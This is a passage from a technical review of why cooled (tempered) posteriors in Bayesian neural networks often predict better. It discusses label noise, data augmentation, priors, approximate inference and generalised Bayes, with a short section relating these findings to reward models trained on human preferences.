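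The formulas for Gaussian processes show why cooling acts like assuming less noise. Tempering leaves the predicted mean unchanged and multiplies the predictive variance by $T$, which is the same as multiplying both the prior variance of the function and the noise variance by $T$. Unlike tempering the weights in the earlier one-number example, this form of tempering also shrinks the noise in a new observation. The calculation is exact, so sampling error cannot be responsible for the effect.

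A softmax classifier's likelihood and prior together imply a noise level, even though the classifier has no noise setting. Kapoor and colleagues show this with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Let $f = (f_1, \dots, f_C)$ be the class probabilities for one training image. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters $a_1, \dots, a_C$ has density proportional to $\prod_c f_c^{a_c - 1}$, and the average of $f_c$ is $a_c$ divided by the sum of the parameters. Setting every parameter to 1 makes all values of $f$ equally plausible.

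Now suppose the label is $y$. Its tempered likelihood is $f_y^{1/T}$, and multiplying the uniform density by this factor raises the parameter for class $y$ from 1 to $1 + 1/T$. The observed class therefore has average probability

$$\langle f_y \rangle = \frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}.$$

| Number of classes | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.01$ | $T = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
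| 100 | 2.0% | 50.5% | 91.0% |

With 100 classes, the ordinary Bayesian posterior would assign an average probability of only 2% to the correct label of a training image, and cooling to $T = 0.01$ would raise this to about 50%. If the labels are nearly certain, the colder posterior describes them better.

The calculation assumes a separate uniform prior for each image, but all images share the same weights. The prior can also change the result greatly. In the two-class case at $T = 1$, a uniform prior implies a one-in-three chance that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. Adlam and colleagues computed this chance for a Gaussian prior with variance 1,000 on the network's outputs and found only 2%, falling to about 0.4% at $T = 0.01$. The table therefore shows the direction of the correction but not its size in a real network. $T = 1$ also works well on CIFAR-10 without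 augmentation, which suggests that a uniform prior greatly overstates the initial uncertainty of real networks.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether a different noise assumption could replace cooling. Their noisy Dirichlet model keeps the ordinary likelihood but adds a prior factor for each training image, a Dirichlet density with every parameter equal to a small number $\alpha$. This factor favours probabilities that are close to one for some class, whichever it is. After one label, the average probability of the observed class is

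$$\langle f_y \rangle = \frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + C\alpha},$$

which equals the tempered value when $\alpha = T$. With 100 classes, $\alpha = 0.01$ again gives 50.5%.

Kapoor and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on augmented CIFAR-10 images. The standard softmax likelihood needed $T = 0.001$ for its best accuracy. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the noisy Dirichlet model was close to its best at $T = 1$, and its accuracy hardly changed with temperature. A stronger assumption of clean labels can therefore replace a cold posterior, but $\alpha$ then has to be tuned instead of $T$. For numerical stability, they also used a Gaussian approximation that turned classification into regression on the network's outputs. The best values of $T$ and $\alpha$ changed with the amount of label noise they added. At high noise on Tiny ImageNet, a larger image benchmark, the noisy Dirichlet model clearly beat tempering.

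Sharpening the softmax differs from tempering the likelihood. Dividing the network's outputs by $T$ before the softmax gives $p^{1/T}/\sum_c p_c^{1/T}$, which is the agreement formula above with $S = 1/T$. For example, suppose a coin has landed heads once and every probability of heads was equally plausible beforehand. As $T$ falls to zero, the sharpened likelihood approaches one for every probability above a half and zero for every probability below it, so the posterior average approaches 0.75. Tempering the likelihood instead concentrates the posterior on a probability of one. On CIFAR-10, Kapoor and colleagues found that sharpening the softmax did not remove the cold posterior effect.

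### Data augmentation

In the usual procedure, each training step replaces an image with one randomly altered copy. Suppose there are $K$ possible copies $t_1(x), \dots, t_K(x)$. Averaged over the random choice, the gradient for an image is the mean of the $K$ gradients. Kapoor and colleagues show that Langevin sampling therefore draws from

$$p_{\text{aug}}(w) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big)^{1/K}.$$

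Each copy's likelihood is raised to the power $1/K$. Real copies fall between two extremes. If all the copies are identical, the $K$ factors multiply to give the ordinary likelihood. If the network's predictions on the copies are unrelated, the exponent amounts to a temperature of $K$ for each copy. Under the uniform prior above, with ten classes and four unrelated copies, the average probability of the observed class on each copy falls from 18% to 12%.

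Cooling to $T = 1/K$ gives each copy its full weight again. That is right for unrelated copies, but it counts an image $K$ times if the copies are identical. The best temperature should therefore depend on how varied the copies are. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using the cross-entropy on test images:

| Augmentation | Approximate number of copies | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
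| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Random crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a mixture of many alterations | Very large | 0.0001 or lower |

Augmentation also worsened the fit to the original training images at a wide range of temperatures, as the softened likelihood predicts.

Nabarro and colleagues reject the softened expression as a likelihood because its class probabilities do not add up to one, and their sum varies from image to image. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of almost 1 on one copy of an image and 0.12 on another. Averaging the losses is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which gives about 0.35 for "cat" and 0.00004 for "dog". Averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.56 and 0.44, which add up to one.

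Their replacements averaged either the probabilities or the outputs before the softmax, over either eight fixed copies of each image or freshly drawn copies. The cold posterior effect remained on CIFAR-10 in every case except averaging the outputs over fixed copies, which predicted clearly worse than the others. The best predictions came from averaging the probabilities over fresh copies at $T = 0.001$.

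An effect can remain even with a valid likelihood, because that likelihood may still describe the labels badly. Averaging makes the probabilities add up to one, but each image still carries the weight of a single label, and nothing in the model reflects that this label is almost certain. Kapoor and colleagues add that people do not label an image by considering all its altered copies, so the averaged model may misdescribe how labels arise. Nabarro and colleagues instead consider the augmented model closer to the truth because augmentation improves predictions, and they tentatively suggest that the lack of an effect without augmentation is the real artefact. Kapoor and colleagues call this "highly questionable" because they see the need for tempering as a sign of a wrong model, and the experiment cannot decide between the two views.

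Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, locate the error in the assumption that copies are independent. They work it out exactly for an unknown mean $\mu$. Each observation has variance $\sigma^2$ around $\mu$, and each of its $K$ copies adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. The average of the copies has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/K$, because the original error is common to all of them. Treating the copies as independent gives $(\sigma^2 + \sigma_\eta^2)/K$, which is too small. Dividing the correct variance by the wrong one gives the temperature that repairs the likelihood:

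$$T^* = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + K\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With ten copies and both variances equal to 1, $T^*$ is 5.5, so ten correlated copies are equivalent to $10/5.5 \approx 1.8$ independent ones. This temperature is warm because the calculation gave every copy full weight. The usual sampler gives each copy a weight of $1/K$, which makes the temperature of the same posterior $5.5/10 = 0.55$, which is cold. Whether the correction counts as heating or cooling depends only on how the likelihood weights the copies.

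If a network treats all augmented copies of an image alike, the copies carry no more information than the image itself, and the usual sampler should need no cooling. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with group convolutions, layers that respond in a regular way when an image is flipped or turned by 90 degrees. When they added 90-degree rotations to the augmentation, the best temperature fell markedly for an ordinary ResNet-20 but hardly moved for one with group convolutions. A version even less sensitive to these changes predicted almost as well at the usual $T = 1$ as at its best temperature, but it clearly needed cooling again when they added random 10-degree rotations, to which it was sensitive. They also found the same best temperature whether they tempered the whole posterior or only the likelihood, which suggests that the fault here lies in the likelihood.

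### Priors

Cooling the whole posterior multiplies the prior variance by $T$, which narrows the spread of weights that the data leave free. For a million such weights with prior variance 1, the typical length of the weight vector falls from 1,000 at $T = 1$ to 100 at $T = 0.01$. If most of the longer vectors produce needlessly complicated functions, cooling helps by removing them from the average. It does not let the data outweigh a bad prior, as tempering the likelihood alone does.

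If the prior is at fault, a better one should remove the need for cooling. To find one, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of ordinary trained networks in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than a Gaussian predicts. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated. They therefore tested heavy-tailed priors (Laplace and Student-t) and a Gaussian prior with correlations between neighbouring filter weights.

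| Network and data | Heavy-tailed priors | Correlated Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Better predictions at $T = 1$; effect removed or reversed | Not part of the comparison |
| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Effect reduced, but mostly worse predictions | Slightly better predictions; effect largely unchanged |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Effect reduced, but worse predictions | Better predictions, especially when cold; effect increased |

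Only the results for fully connected networks support the idea that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect, because the new priors improved those networks' predictions at $T = 1$. In the smaller convolutional networks, all priors performed similarly at $T = 1$, and the effect shrank under heavy-tailed priors because cooling made predictions under those priors worse. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) overgeneralizes when it cites the finding as showing that the effect tends to vanish under heavy-tailed priors.

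The effect that the new priors removed was also small. Fortuin and colleagues report its size mainly as curves, but Kapoor and colleagues put the gain in test accuracy from cooling under a Gaussian prior on Fashion-MNIST at about 0.25%. In the later comparison by Cheng and colleagues, heavier-tailed priors made little difference.

Cooling can also change the shape of the prior. Kapoor and colleagues show that cooling a Student-t prior with $\nu$ degrees of freedom to temperature $T$ gives another Student-t with $(\nu + 1)/T - 1$ degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean heavier tails. With $\nu = 3$ and $T = 0.1$, the cooled prior has 39 degrees of freedom and is nearly Gaussian. Comparing temperatures under this prior therefore also compares lighter and heavier tails.

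Noci and colleagues varied the influence of the prior by changing the amount of data. The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples while the log-prior stays fixed, so a bad prior should do the most harm on small datasets. On SVHN without augmentation, the full training set showed no cold posterior effect, but random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images did, and the effect was stronger in smaller subsets. If curation were the cause, the best temperature should be the same at every size. Smaller subsets of MNIST and IMDB also showed the effect, but on CIFAR-10 even small subsets showed almost none.

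A toy problem suggests what is wrong with the prior. Noci and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clusters for which the best possible boundary is a straight line, and fitted a network with one hidden layer. With 32 points, the network's boundary was simpler at $T = 0.01$ than at $T = 1$, and cooling again helped more with less data. Kapoor and colleagues object that Bayesian networks have a separate problem with extremely small datasets, because the posterior remains too wide in some directions. This problem still comes from the prior, but we may learn little from it about full-sized benchmarks.

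Kapoor and colleagues tried Gaussian priors of several widths on augmented CIFAR-10, at $T = 1$ with a fixed step size, and none matched the accuracy of the cold posterior. The narrower prior implicit in a cold posterior therefore does not explain all of the accuracy gain on that dataset.

### From curated images to human preferences

Data augmentation is the best-established reason that cooling helps on CIFAR-10. Cooling stops helping when augmentation is removed, more varied copies require lower temperatures, and networks that produce the same output for every copy need less cooling. The Galaxy Zoo comparison shows that curation can increase the benefit of cooling, but CIFAR-10's own curation was not enough to produce that benefit. For regression with exact inference, there is a proof that cooling corrects for assuming too much noise, which explains why cooling helps when labels are clean.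 The evidence that cooling corrects a bad prior is convincing only for fully connected networks and small datasets.

Reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, and people often disagree about which is better. None of these studies tested such labels, so we can only infer from the mechanisms whether the findings apply to them. Adlam and colleagues come closest, contrasting clean academic benchmarks with commercial datasets whose labels come from user behaviour.

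The argument that clean labels justify cooling should not carry over to unfiltered preferences. Suppose a second person would make the same choice 75% of the time. In the two-class Dirichlet calculation, $T = 0.5$ gives the observed choice an average probability of 75%, while $T = 0.01$ gives it 99%, which is far too confident. If the prior already favours confident predictions, a temperature above one could even be needed, as in the regression example with underestimated noise. Aitchison's experiment with noisy labels also suggests that cooling is less justified when labels are not clean.

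Curation would matter again if developers kept only the comparisons on which several annotators agreed. A cold posterior might then score well on a test set filtered the same way but be overconfident about the ambiguous comparisons that the filter removed. If three annotators each prefer one answer with probability 0.9, that answer would be preferred with probability 0.9986 in the filtered data, but a new annotator would still disagree one time in ten.

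The augmentation fault does not depend on clean labels, so it could also occur wherever developers train on altered copies of a comparison. Its strength would depend on the alteration. Swapping the order of the answers should not soften the likelihood in a reward model that scores each answer separately, because the difference between the scores stays the same. Paraphrasing the answers could soften it, because the copies keep the same human label but may receive different scores.

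A bad prior could also matter for preference data, especially when a large network is trained on few comparisons. But the same heavy-tailed priors helped fully connected networks and harmed convolutional ones, so these experiments give no reason to expect a particular prior or temperature to suit a language model.

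## Whether the effect proves the model is misspecified

Each of these faults can make a colder posterior predict better. Many researchers also reason in the opposite direction, from the better predictions to a fault in the model. Their argument has three premises:

1. With a correct model and exact inference, $T = 1$ predicts best on average.
2. In practice, colder posteriors predict better.
3. Inference in those experiments was accurate enough.

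Some researchers conclude from the effect that the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters, or none plausible under the prior, describes how the data arose. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, treat this as the main argument in earlier explanations of the effect and try to refine it.

### What "best on average" means

The average in the first premise covers three random draws: true weights from the prior, training labels from the network with those weights, and a new label from the same network. To see why $T = 1$ wins, take any training set $D$ and new input $x$. If the model is correct, the new label has the distribution $p(y \mid x, D)$, which is the posterior average at $T = 1$. Someone who predicts with another distribution $q$ has an expected loss of

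$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D) \log q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Choosing the most probable class under $p$ also gives the highest expected accuracy.

*Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors* (2024) contrasts this guarantee, which holds on average over the prior, with a worst-case guarantee. $T = 1$ need not be best for a particular set of true weights, and a benchmark has only one training set and one true labelling process.

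The earlier one-number model shows how often chance favours another temperature. After ten observations, the cold posterior predicts a new observation with variance $1 + T/11$ around the posterior mean $m$. If the true mean is $\mu$, the variance that gives the lowest expected loss is $1 + (\mu - m)^2$, so the best temperature is

$$T^* = 11(\mu - m)^2.$$

When the model is correct, $\mu - m$ has variance $1/11$, so $T^*$ is the square of a standard normal variable. Its mean is one, but it is below one for 68% of datasets, and on those a correct model with exact inference would show a cold posterior effect. Setting $T = 1$ is still best on average because a predictive distribution that is too narrow performs badly on the remaining datasets.

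Chance matters less when a model has many unknowns. With 1,000 independent means, estimated and scored together, the best temperature is the average of 1,000 such squares and typically differs from one by about 0.045. A neural network's weights are not independent means, but the calculation suggests that chance is a poor explanation for a best temperature of 0.1 or lower. Rerunning a sampler with new random seeds does not test for this kind of chance, because the training set stays the same.

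The first premise holds up in simulations. Aitchison drew data from a known Gaussian process at 50 input points, and the best temperature stayed around one when both training and testing used the correct likelihood.

With enough data, temperature should hardly matter. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that tempering does not change predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. In the one-number model with 10,000 observations, the predictive variance is 1.0001 at $T = 1$ and 1.00001 at $T = 0.1$. A visible effect of temperature therefore suggests that the data leave the posterior wide in directions that affect predictions.

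### Whether colder is better depends on the measure

The second premise is well supported for CIFAR-10 with data augmentation but not without it. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) says researchers increasingly recognize that colder temperatures do not always improve predictions.

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, show how much the answer depends on the measure. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST). They fitted a Laplace approximation around each network, using the prior variance that made the training data most probable, and averaged the predictions of 100 networks sampled from it. As $T$ falls to zero, the approximation shrinks to the trained network, so the coldest setting is equivalent to ordinary training.

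Without augmentation, accuracy was almost always best at the coldest temperatures. For cross-entropy, the best temperature was below one, equal to one or above one, depending on the dataset. Warmer temperatures could improve calibration, but this lowered accuracy except on Fashion-MNIST. The pattern was similar with augmentation on the two CIFAR datasets. The cold posterior effect was therefore less consistent across datasets when measured by cross-entropy than by accuracy.

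These results also differ from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, in which the posterior at $T = 1$ beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10 by six points. A Gaussian fitted around one solution can place samples where the real loss is high, and cooling moves them back toward that solution. The coldest temperature may therefore perform best more because of the approximation than because of the posterior.

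### Approximate inference can produce the effect by itself

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that mean-field variational inference can make predictions too uncertain even when the likelihood and prior are both correct (*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*). This can happen even though the method usually makes the posterior over weights too narrow, which suggests that the posterior needs warming.

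Their proof concerns linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the exact posterior is known. Let $\alpha$ be the prior precision of each of $d$ weights and $A$ the matrix of precision that the data add. The exact posterior covariance is $\Sigma = (A + \alpha I)^{-1}$. The mean-field covariance $S$ is diagonal, and each entry is the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The trace of a matrix, written $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S) = d$. Since $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$ as well, substituting $\Sigma^{-1} = A + \alpha I$ into both gives

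$$\mathrm{tr}(AS) - \mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma) = \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{tr}\,S\big) \geq 0.$$

The right-hand side is the total variance in the weights that the approximation misses. The left-hand side is proportional to the extra variance in the approximation's predictions, averaged over the training inputs. The more the approximation understates the uncertainty about the weights, the more it overstates the uncertainty of its predictions on inputs like the training data.

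Suppose the training inputs all point in one direction, with equal values for every feature. Let the exact posterior have precision 100 in that direction and 1 in all the others. For test inputs of length one, the variances are:

| | Inputs in the training direction | Inputs at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean-field, 2 weights | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Temperature that restores the exact variance | 0.505 | 50.5 |
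| Mean-field, 1,024 weights | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Temperature that restores the exact variance | 0.011 | 1.10 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field posterior is almost as wide as the prior along the direction in which all the data lie, because it represents one well-determined combination of weights with 1,024 separate variances. Cooling the whole posterior to $T = 0.011$ corrects the predictions for familiar inputs but would make predictions for unfamiliar inputs far too confident. Odgers and colleagues prefer it here to tempering only the likelihood because it leaves the mean unchanged.

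They also found this pattern on real regression datasets, using a linear model with 500 fixed nonlinear features so that they could compute the exact posterior. On test inputs similar to the training data, the approximation came closest to the exact predictions at temperatures below one. On unfamiliar inputs, the best temperature was always higher, and often above one. Their evidence from neural networks is preliminary. On a one-dimensional curve, a mean-field network 512 units wide gave much wider intervals than one with 16 units.

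Cheng and colleagues compared seven methods on image classifiers and found that the benefit of cooling depended more on the method than on the prior. Cooling helped mean-field inference much more than it helped networks trained together. The two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, predicted worst even at their best temperatures. A Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear around the trained weights gave mixed results, and the networks trained together often matched or beat ordinary training.

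All seven methods used the same data and softmax likelihood. If a faulty likelihood caused the whole effect, accurate versions of all seven should show it about equally, so the large differences suggest that inference errors contribute. The prior is harder to rule out, because the experiments changed its shape but not its scale. The weak effect in jointly trained networks does not prove that the effect would be absent under the exact posterior. In those methods, the posterior pulls the networks towards good fits while a repulsive term keeps them apart, and cooling strengthens the pull. If the repulsion is already weak, cooling changes little, whatever the exact posterior looks like.

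Cooling can also help when there are few samples. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) imagine estimating the mean of a standard Gaussian with ten million dimensions from ten samples. The true mean is zero, but the sample average has a length of about 1,000. Sampling at $T = 0.01$ would reduce this error to 100. However, this example averages weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages predictions. A shortage of samples could not explain the benefit of cooling in the original CIFAR-10 run.

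The third premise therefore fails for mean-field inference, but not everywhere. Adlam and colleagues obtained a cold posterior effect with exact inference by assuming too much noise, so the effect does not require poor inference. The best evidence of a faulty model comes from experiments that keep the same sampler and change the suspected part of the model. In one such experiment on CIFAR-10, turning augmentation off reversed the effect of cooling, which is strong evidence that augmentation was responsible there.

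### Whether a cold posterior effect implies underfitting

Zhang and colleagues argue that misspecification alone is too broad an explanation, because a wrong model can also overfit and need warming. They connect the cold posterior effect with underfitting instead. The proofs, which also appear in the thesis by Zhang, concern the likelihood-tempered posterior. Let

$$B(\beta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \log \langle p(y \mid x, w) \rangle_\beta$$

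be the expected loss of the averaged prediction on a new example from the true data distribution. They define a cold posterior effect as a negative slope of $B$ at $\beta = 1$, so that slight cooling lowers the test loss. By the covariance identity for posterior averages, the average training loss always falls at the same time. If there is an effect, a slightly colder posterior thus has lower loss on both the training data and new data, which is what underfitting means here.

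The theorem is correct but adds little to the observation that cooling helps. Cooling the likelihood lowers the average training loss in every model where the loss varies between weights, whether the model is right or wrong. Only the fall in test loss needs to be tested by experiment, and that fall is the cold posterior effect itself. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that the effect has several possible causes, all of which seem to stem from underfitting or from overestimating the noise in the labels. Underfitting, defined this way, describes what the causes have in common but does not identify any of them.

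Zhang and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur only if the average training loss at $T = 1$ is above the lowest loss that any weights achieve. Practically any posterior with some spread meets this condition, because the average equals the minimum only if the posterior puts all its probability on weights with the minimum loss. In the one-number example with a sample mean of 1, the average total loss exceeds the minimum by $5(0.091^2 + 0.091) \approx 0.496$, even though the model is correct and $T = 1$ is best on average.

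A more informative result from the same proofs gives the exact slope. Applying the covariance identity to $\langle p(y \mid x, w) \rangle_\beta$ yields

$$\frac{dB}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\langle p(y \mid x, w)\, nL_n \rangle_\beta}{\langle p(y \mid x, w) \rangle_\beta}\right] - \langle nL_n \rangle_\beta.$$

The fraction is the average loss on the old training data after the posterior is also updated on the new example. Slight cooling therefore helps exactly when one more example would, on average, make the posterior fit the old data better. If the new example would not change that fit, the slope is zero.

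The one-number example shows that the effect can occur without misspecification. If the true mean is 1, one more observation lowers the average excess training loss from 0.496 to 0.486, so cooling helps. If the true mean is 0.8, the new observation raises it to 0.501, so warming helps. Both true means are plausible under the prior and the data. The slope averaged over all the means the posterior allows is exactly zero, in agreement with the first premise.

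In experiments on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues sampled convolutional networks with Langevin dynamics and used ten samples per posterior. A prior with a standard deviation of only 0.0005 produced severe underfitting and a strong effect. Widening it to 1 greatly reduced the effect, and so did using a larger network. These results show that too strong a prior can cause the effect, but 0.0005 is so narrow that they provide little evidence about the priors people ordinarily use.

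They also found that standard image augmentations made cooling more helpful. When they instead scrambled the pixels of the training images in one fixed way, cooling increased the average test loss of the sampled networks. The covariance identity explains the difference. Cooling favours weights with a low loss on the augmented data, which lowers the test loss only if such weights also tend to do well on real test images.

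The theorem does not apply directly to the original experiments, which tempered the whole posterior. Cooling the prior as well can move probability towards smaller weights that fit the training data worse, so the training loss need not fall. Zhang and colleagues, who found a weaker effect in larger networks, give this as a reason why Wenzel and colleagues found a stronger one. They also acknowledge that the slope at $\beta = 1$ can miss an improvement that appears only at much lower temperatures.

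### Tempering as ordinary inference in another model

A tempered likelihood is not a proper likelihood, because its probabilities do not add up to one. Zhang and colleagues reply that the resulting posterior is still an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. To show this, divide each tempered probability by its sum over the classes:

$$q_\beta(y \mid x, w) = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^\beta}{Z_\beta(x, w)}, \qquad Z_\beta(x, w) = \sum_c p(c \mid x, w)^\beta.$$

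Now $q_\beta$ is a proper likelihood. Writing $p^\beta$ as $q_\beta Z_\beta$ and grouping the factors that do not involve the labels gives

$$p_\beta(w) \propto \underbrace{\Big[p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} Z_\beta(x_i, w)\Big]}_{\text{new prior}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_\beta(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The new likelihood is more confident than the old one. At $T = 0.5$, a probability of 0.9 in a two-class problem becomes $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.988$. The new prior also favours confidence, because $Z_\beta$ is largest when one class has nearly all the probability. At this temperature, an image contributes a factor of 0.98 if the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.5 if it gives them equal probabilities. Over 100 images, the prior favours the confident network over the one with equal probabilities by a factor of about $10^{29}$, whether or not its answers are right.

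For regression with Gaussian noise, the sum over classes becomes an integral. If the network predicts $f$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, then

$$p(y \mid x, w)^\beta \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\beta\,(y - f)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is the shape of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/\beta$. The thesis by Zhang misprints this as $\sigma^2/\beta^2$. At $T = 0.1$, a noise variance of 1 becomes 0.1, not 0.01. The integral of $p^\beta$ over $y$ is

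$$Z_\beta = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{(1-\beta)/2}\,\beta^{-1/2}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is known, the normalising constant of the tempered Gaussian likelihood is the same for all weights, so the prior does not change. If the model also learns $\sigma^2$, the constants for the $n$ training inputs multiply its prior by $(\sigma^2)^{-n(\beta-1)/2}$, which favours low noise when $\beta$ exceeds one. The thesis omits the factor of one half in this exponent.

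The rewriting shows that tempering can be Bayesian, but not that the new model is sensible. The model's prior depends on the training inputs and changes with each one added. Someone who adopted this model would have to believe, before seeing any labels, that the network is probably confident on whichever images happen to be in the training set. Curation could justify part of that belief, since curators keep the clear cases.

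Zhang and colleagues go further and infer that when cooling helps, the new likelihood and prior are less misspecified than the old ones. This does not follow from the test scores. As Wilson and Izmailov point out, the new model has the same posterior as the cooled original but makes different predictions. The experiments predict with the original likelihood $p$, whereas the new model would predict with $q_\beta$. In the one-number example at $T = 0.1$, the predictive variance is about 1.01 with $p$ and about 0.11 with $q_\beta$. If the observations have variance 1, the new model is badly overconfident, even if the shared posterior is an improvement. A fair test of the new model would score the predictions it makes with $q_\beta$.

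### Whether temperature repairs the likelihood or prior

Pitas and Arbel object to treating the temperature as a correction to the likelihood or prior at all. They argue that Bayesian theory does not promise what benchmarks measure, namely low loss on new data from one fixed source. PAC-Bayes bounds do address this. They limit the expected test loss with high probability over the choice of training set. One such bound holds, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every distribution $\rho$ over the weights:

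$$\langle L \rangle_\rho \leq \langle L_n \rangle_\rho + \frac{1}{n\beta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, p(w)) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(\beta, n)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss on new data, and $\Psi$ measures how far training and test losses can differ under the prior. For a given $\beta$, the likelihood-tempered posterior minimises the right-hand side. A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the prior but also changes $\Psi$, so $\beta = 1$ is not necessarily the best choice for a finite dataset.

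This does not contradict the first premise, since the bound concerns one fixed data source and the premise concerns an average over sources drawn from the prior. It shows why someone who wants good performance on a particular source might tune $\beta$ without first deciding that the model is wrong. But the temperature with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest test loss, and Pitas and Arbel acknowledge that such bounds are often loose. In their experiments on the four image datasets, though, a related bound for classification errors closely tracked the measured test error as the temperature changed.

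They then derived a bound for a network linearized around its trained weights. In this bound, the effect of temperature depends on the noise and prior variances, but also on the curvature of the loss and the distance of the trained weights from the prior mean. To check this, they took ten networks per dataset with similar training and test errors and fitted a Laplace approximation to each. At some temperatures, the test error differed considerably among the ten approximations. All ten had the same data, likelihood and prior, so they concluded that temperature cannot simply be correcting a wrong noise assumption.

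The differences between the ten networks come from approximating the posterior around a single solution. An exact posterior covers all solutions, so it would not depend on which one training found. The experiment therefore shows that temperature also compensates for approximate inference, as it does in mean-field regression, but it does not show that temperature never corrects the likelihood. A difference in error at one temperature does not prove that the ten networks have different best temperatures.

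### Whether anyone should expect $T = 1$ to be best

Wilson and Izmailov accept that the model is misspecified, but they hold that every model is, and that it would be "highly surprising" if $T = 1$ were best for virtually any realistic model and dataset. Neural networks are an especially clear case, because practitioners usually take a standard architecture without asking whether its capacity suits the data. In their view, tempering the posterior because the model is known to be wrong is more faithful to Bayesian principles than pretending that the model is right. They would temper essentially any model where this is practical, and they cite earlier work that recommends learning the temperature from data, for instance by cross-validation. They answer the objection that cooling overcounts the data by arguing that an accepted practice, choosing the prior's variance by how well it explains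 the training data, also uses the same data twice.

This reply makes the conclusion that the model is misspecified uninteresting, since we already knew that a neural network does not describe photographs perfectly. It also weakens the objection that tuning the temperature is illegitimate. But it explains only why the best temperature should differ from one, not why it should be lower or by how much. Wilson and Izmailov themselves say that theoretical benefits under misspecification are easier to prove for temperatures above one. A best temperature of 0.01 therefore still needs a specific explanation, such as softened labels from augmentation or a mean-field approximation that has failed to learn from the data.

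## What a temperature other than one stands for

Bayes' rule gives the data a weight of $\beta = 1$ because it assumes that the likelihood describes how the labels arose. Generalised Bayes drops this assumption and treats learning as a trade-off between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, developed this approach for any loss function, with the negative log-likelihood as a special case. A temperature other than one then needs no special justification, but the analyst has to choose its value.

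### An exchange rate between fit and prior

Generalised Bayes has the same objective as mean-field variational inference, but it searches over every distribution $q$ on the weights, not just a restricted family. It looks for the $q$ with the lowest total cost

$$n\langle L_n \rangle_q + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

To find the minimum, multiply by $\beta$ and write both terms as one average:

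$$\beta n\langle L_n \rangle_q + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \left\langle \log \frac{q(w)}{e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\,p(w)} \right\rangle_q = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta) - \log Z(\beta).$$

$Z(\beta)$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p_\beta$. The likelihood-tempered posterior is therefore the exact solution.

The temperature $T = 1/\beta$ is thus how much the training loss must fall to justify each unit of divergence from the prior. The one-number example with ten observations shows the effect of each temperature. The excess training loss here is the average total loss minus its minimum.

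| Temperature | Excess training loss | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.75 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.45 and increases the divergence by 1.14. The loss plus the weighted divergence therefore rises by 0.69 if the divergence has a weight of 1, but falls by about 0.34 if the weight is 0.1.

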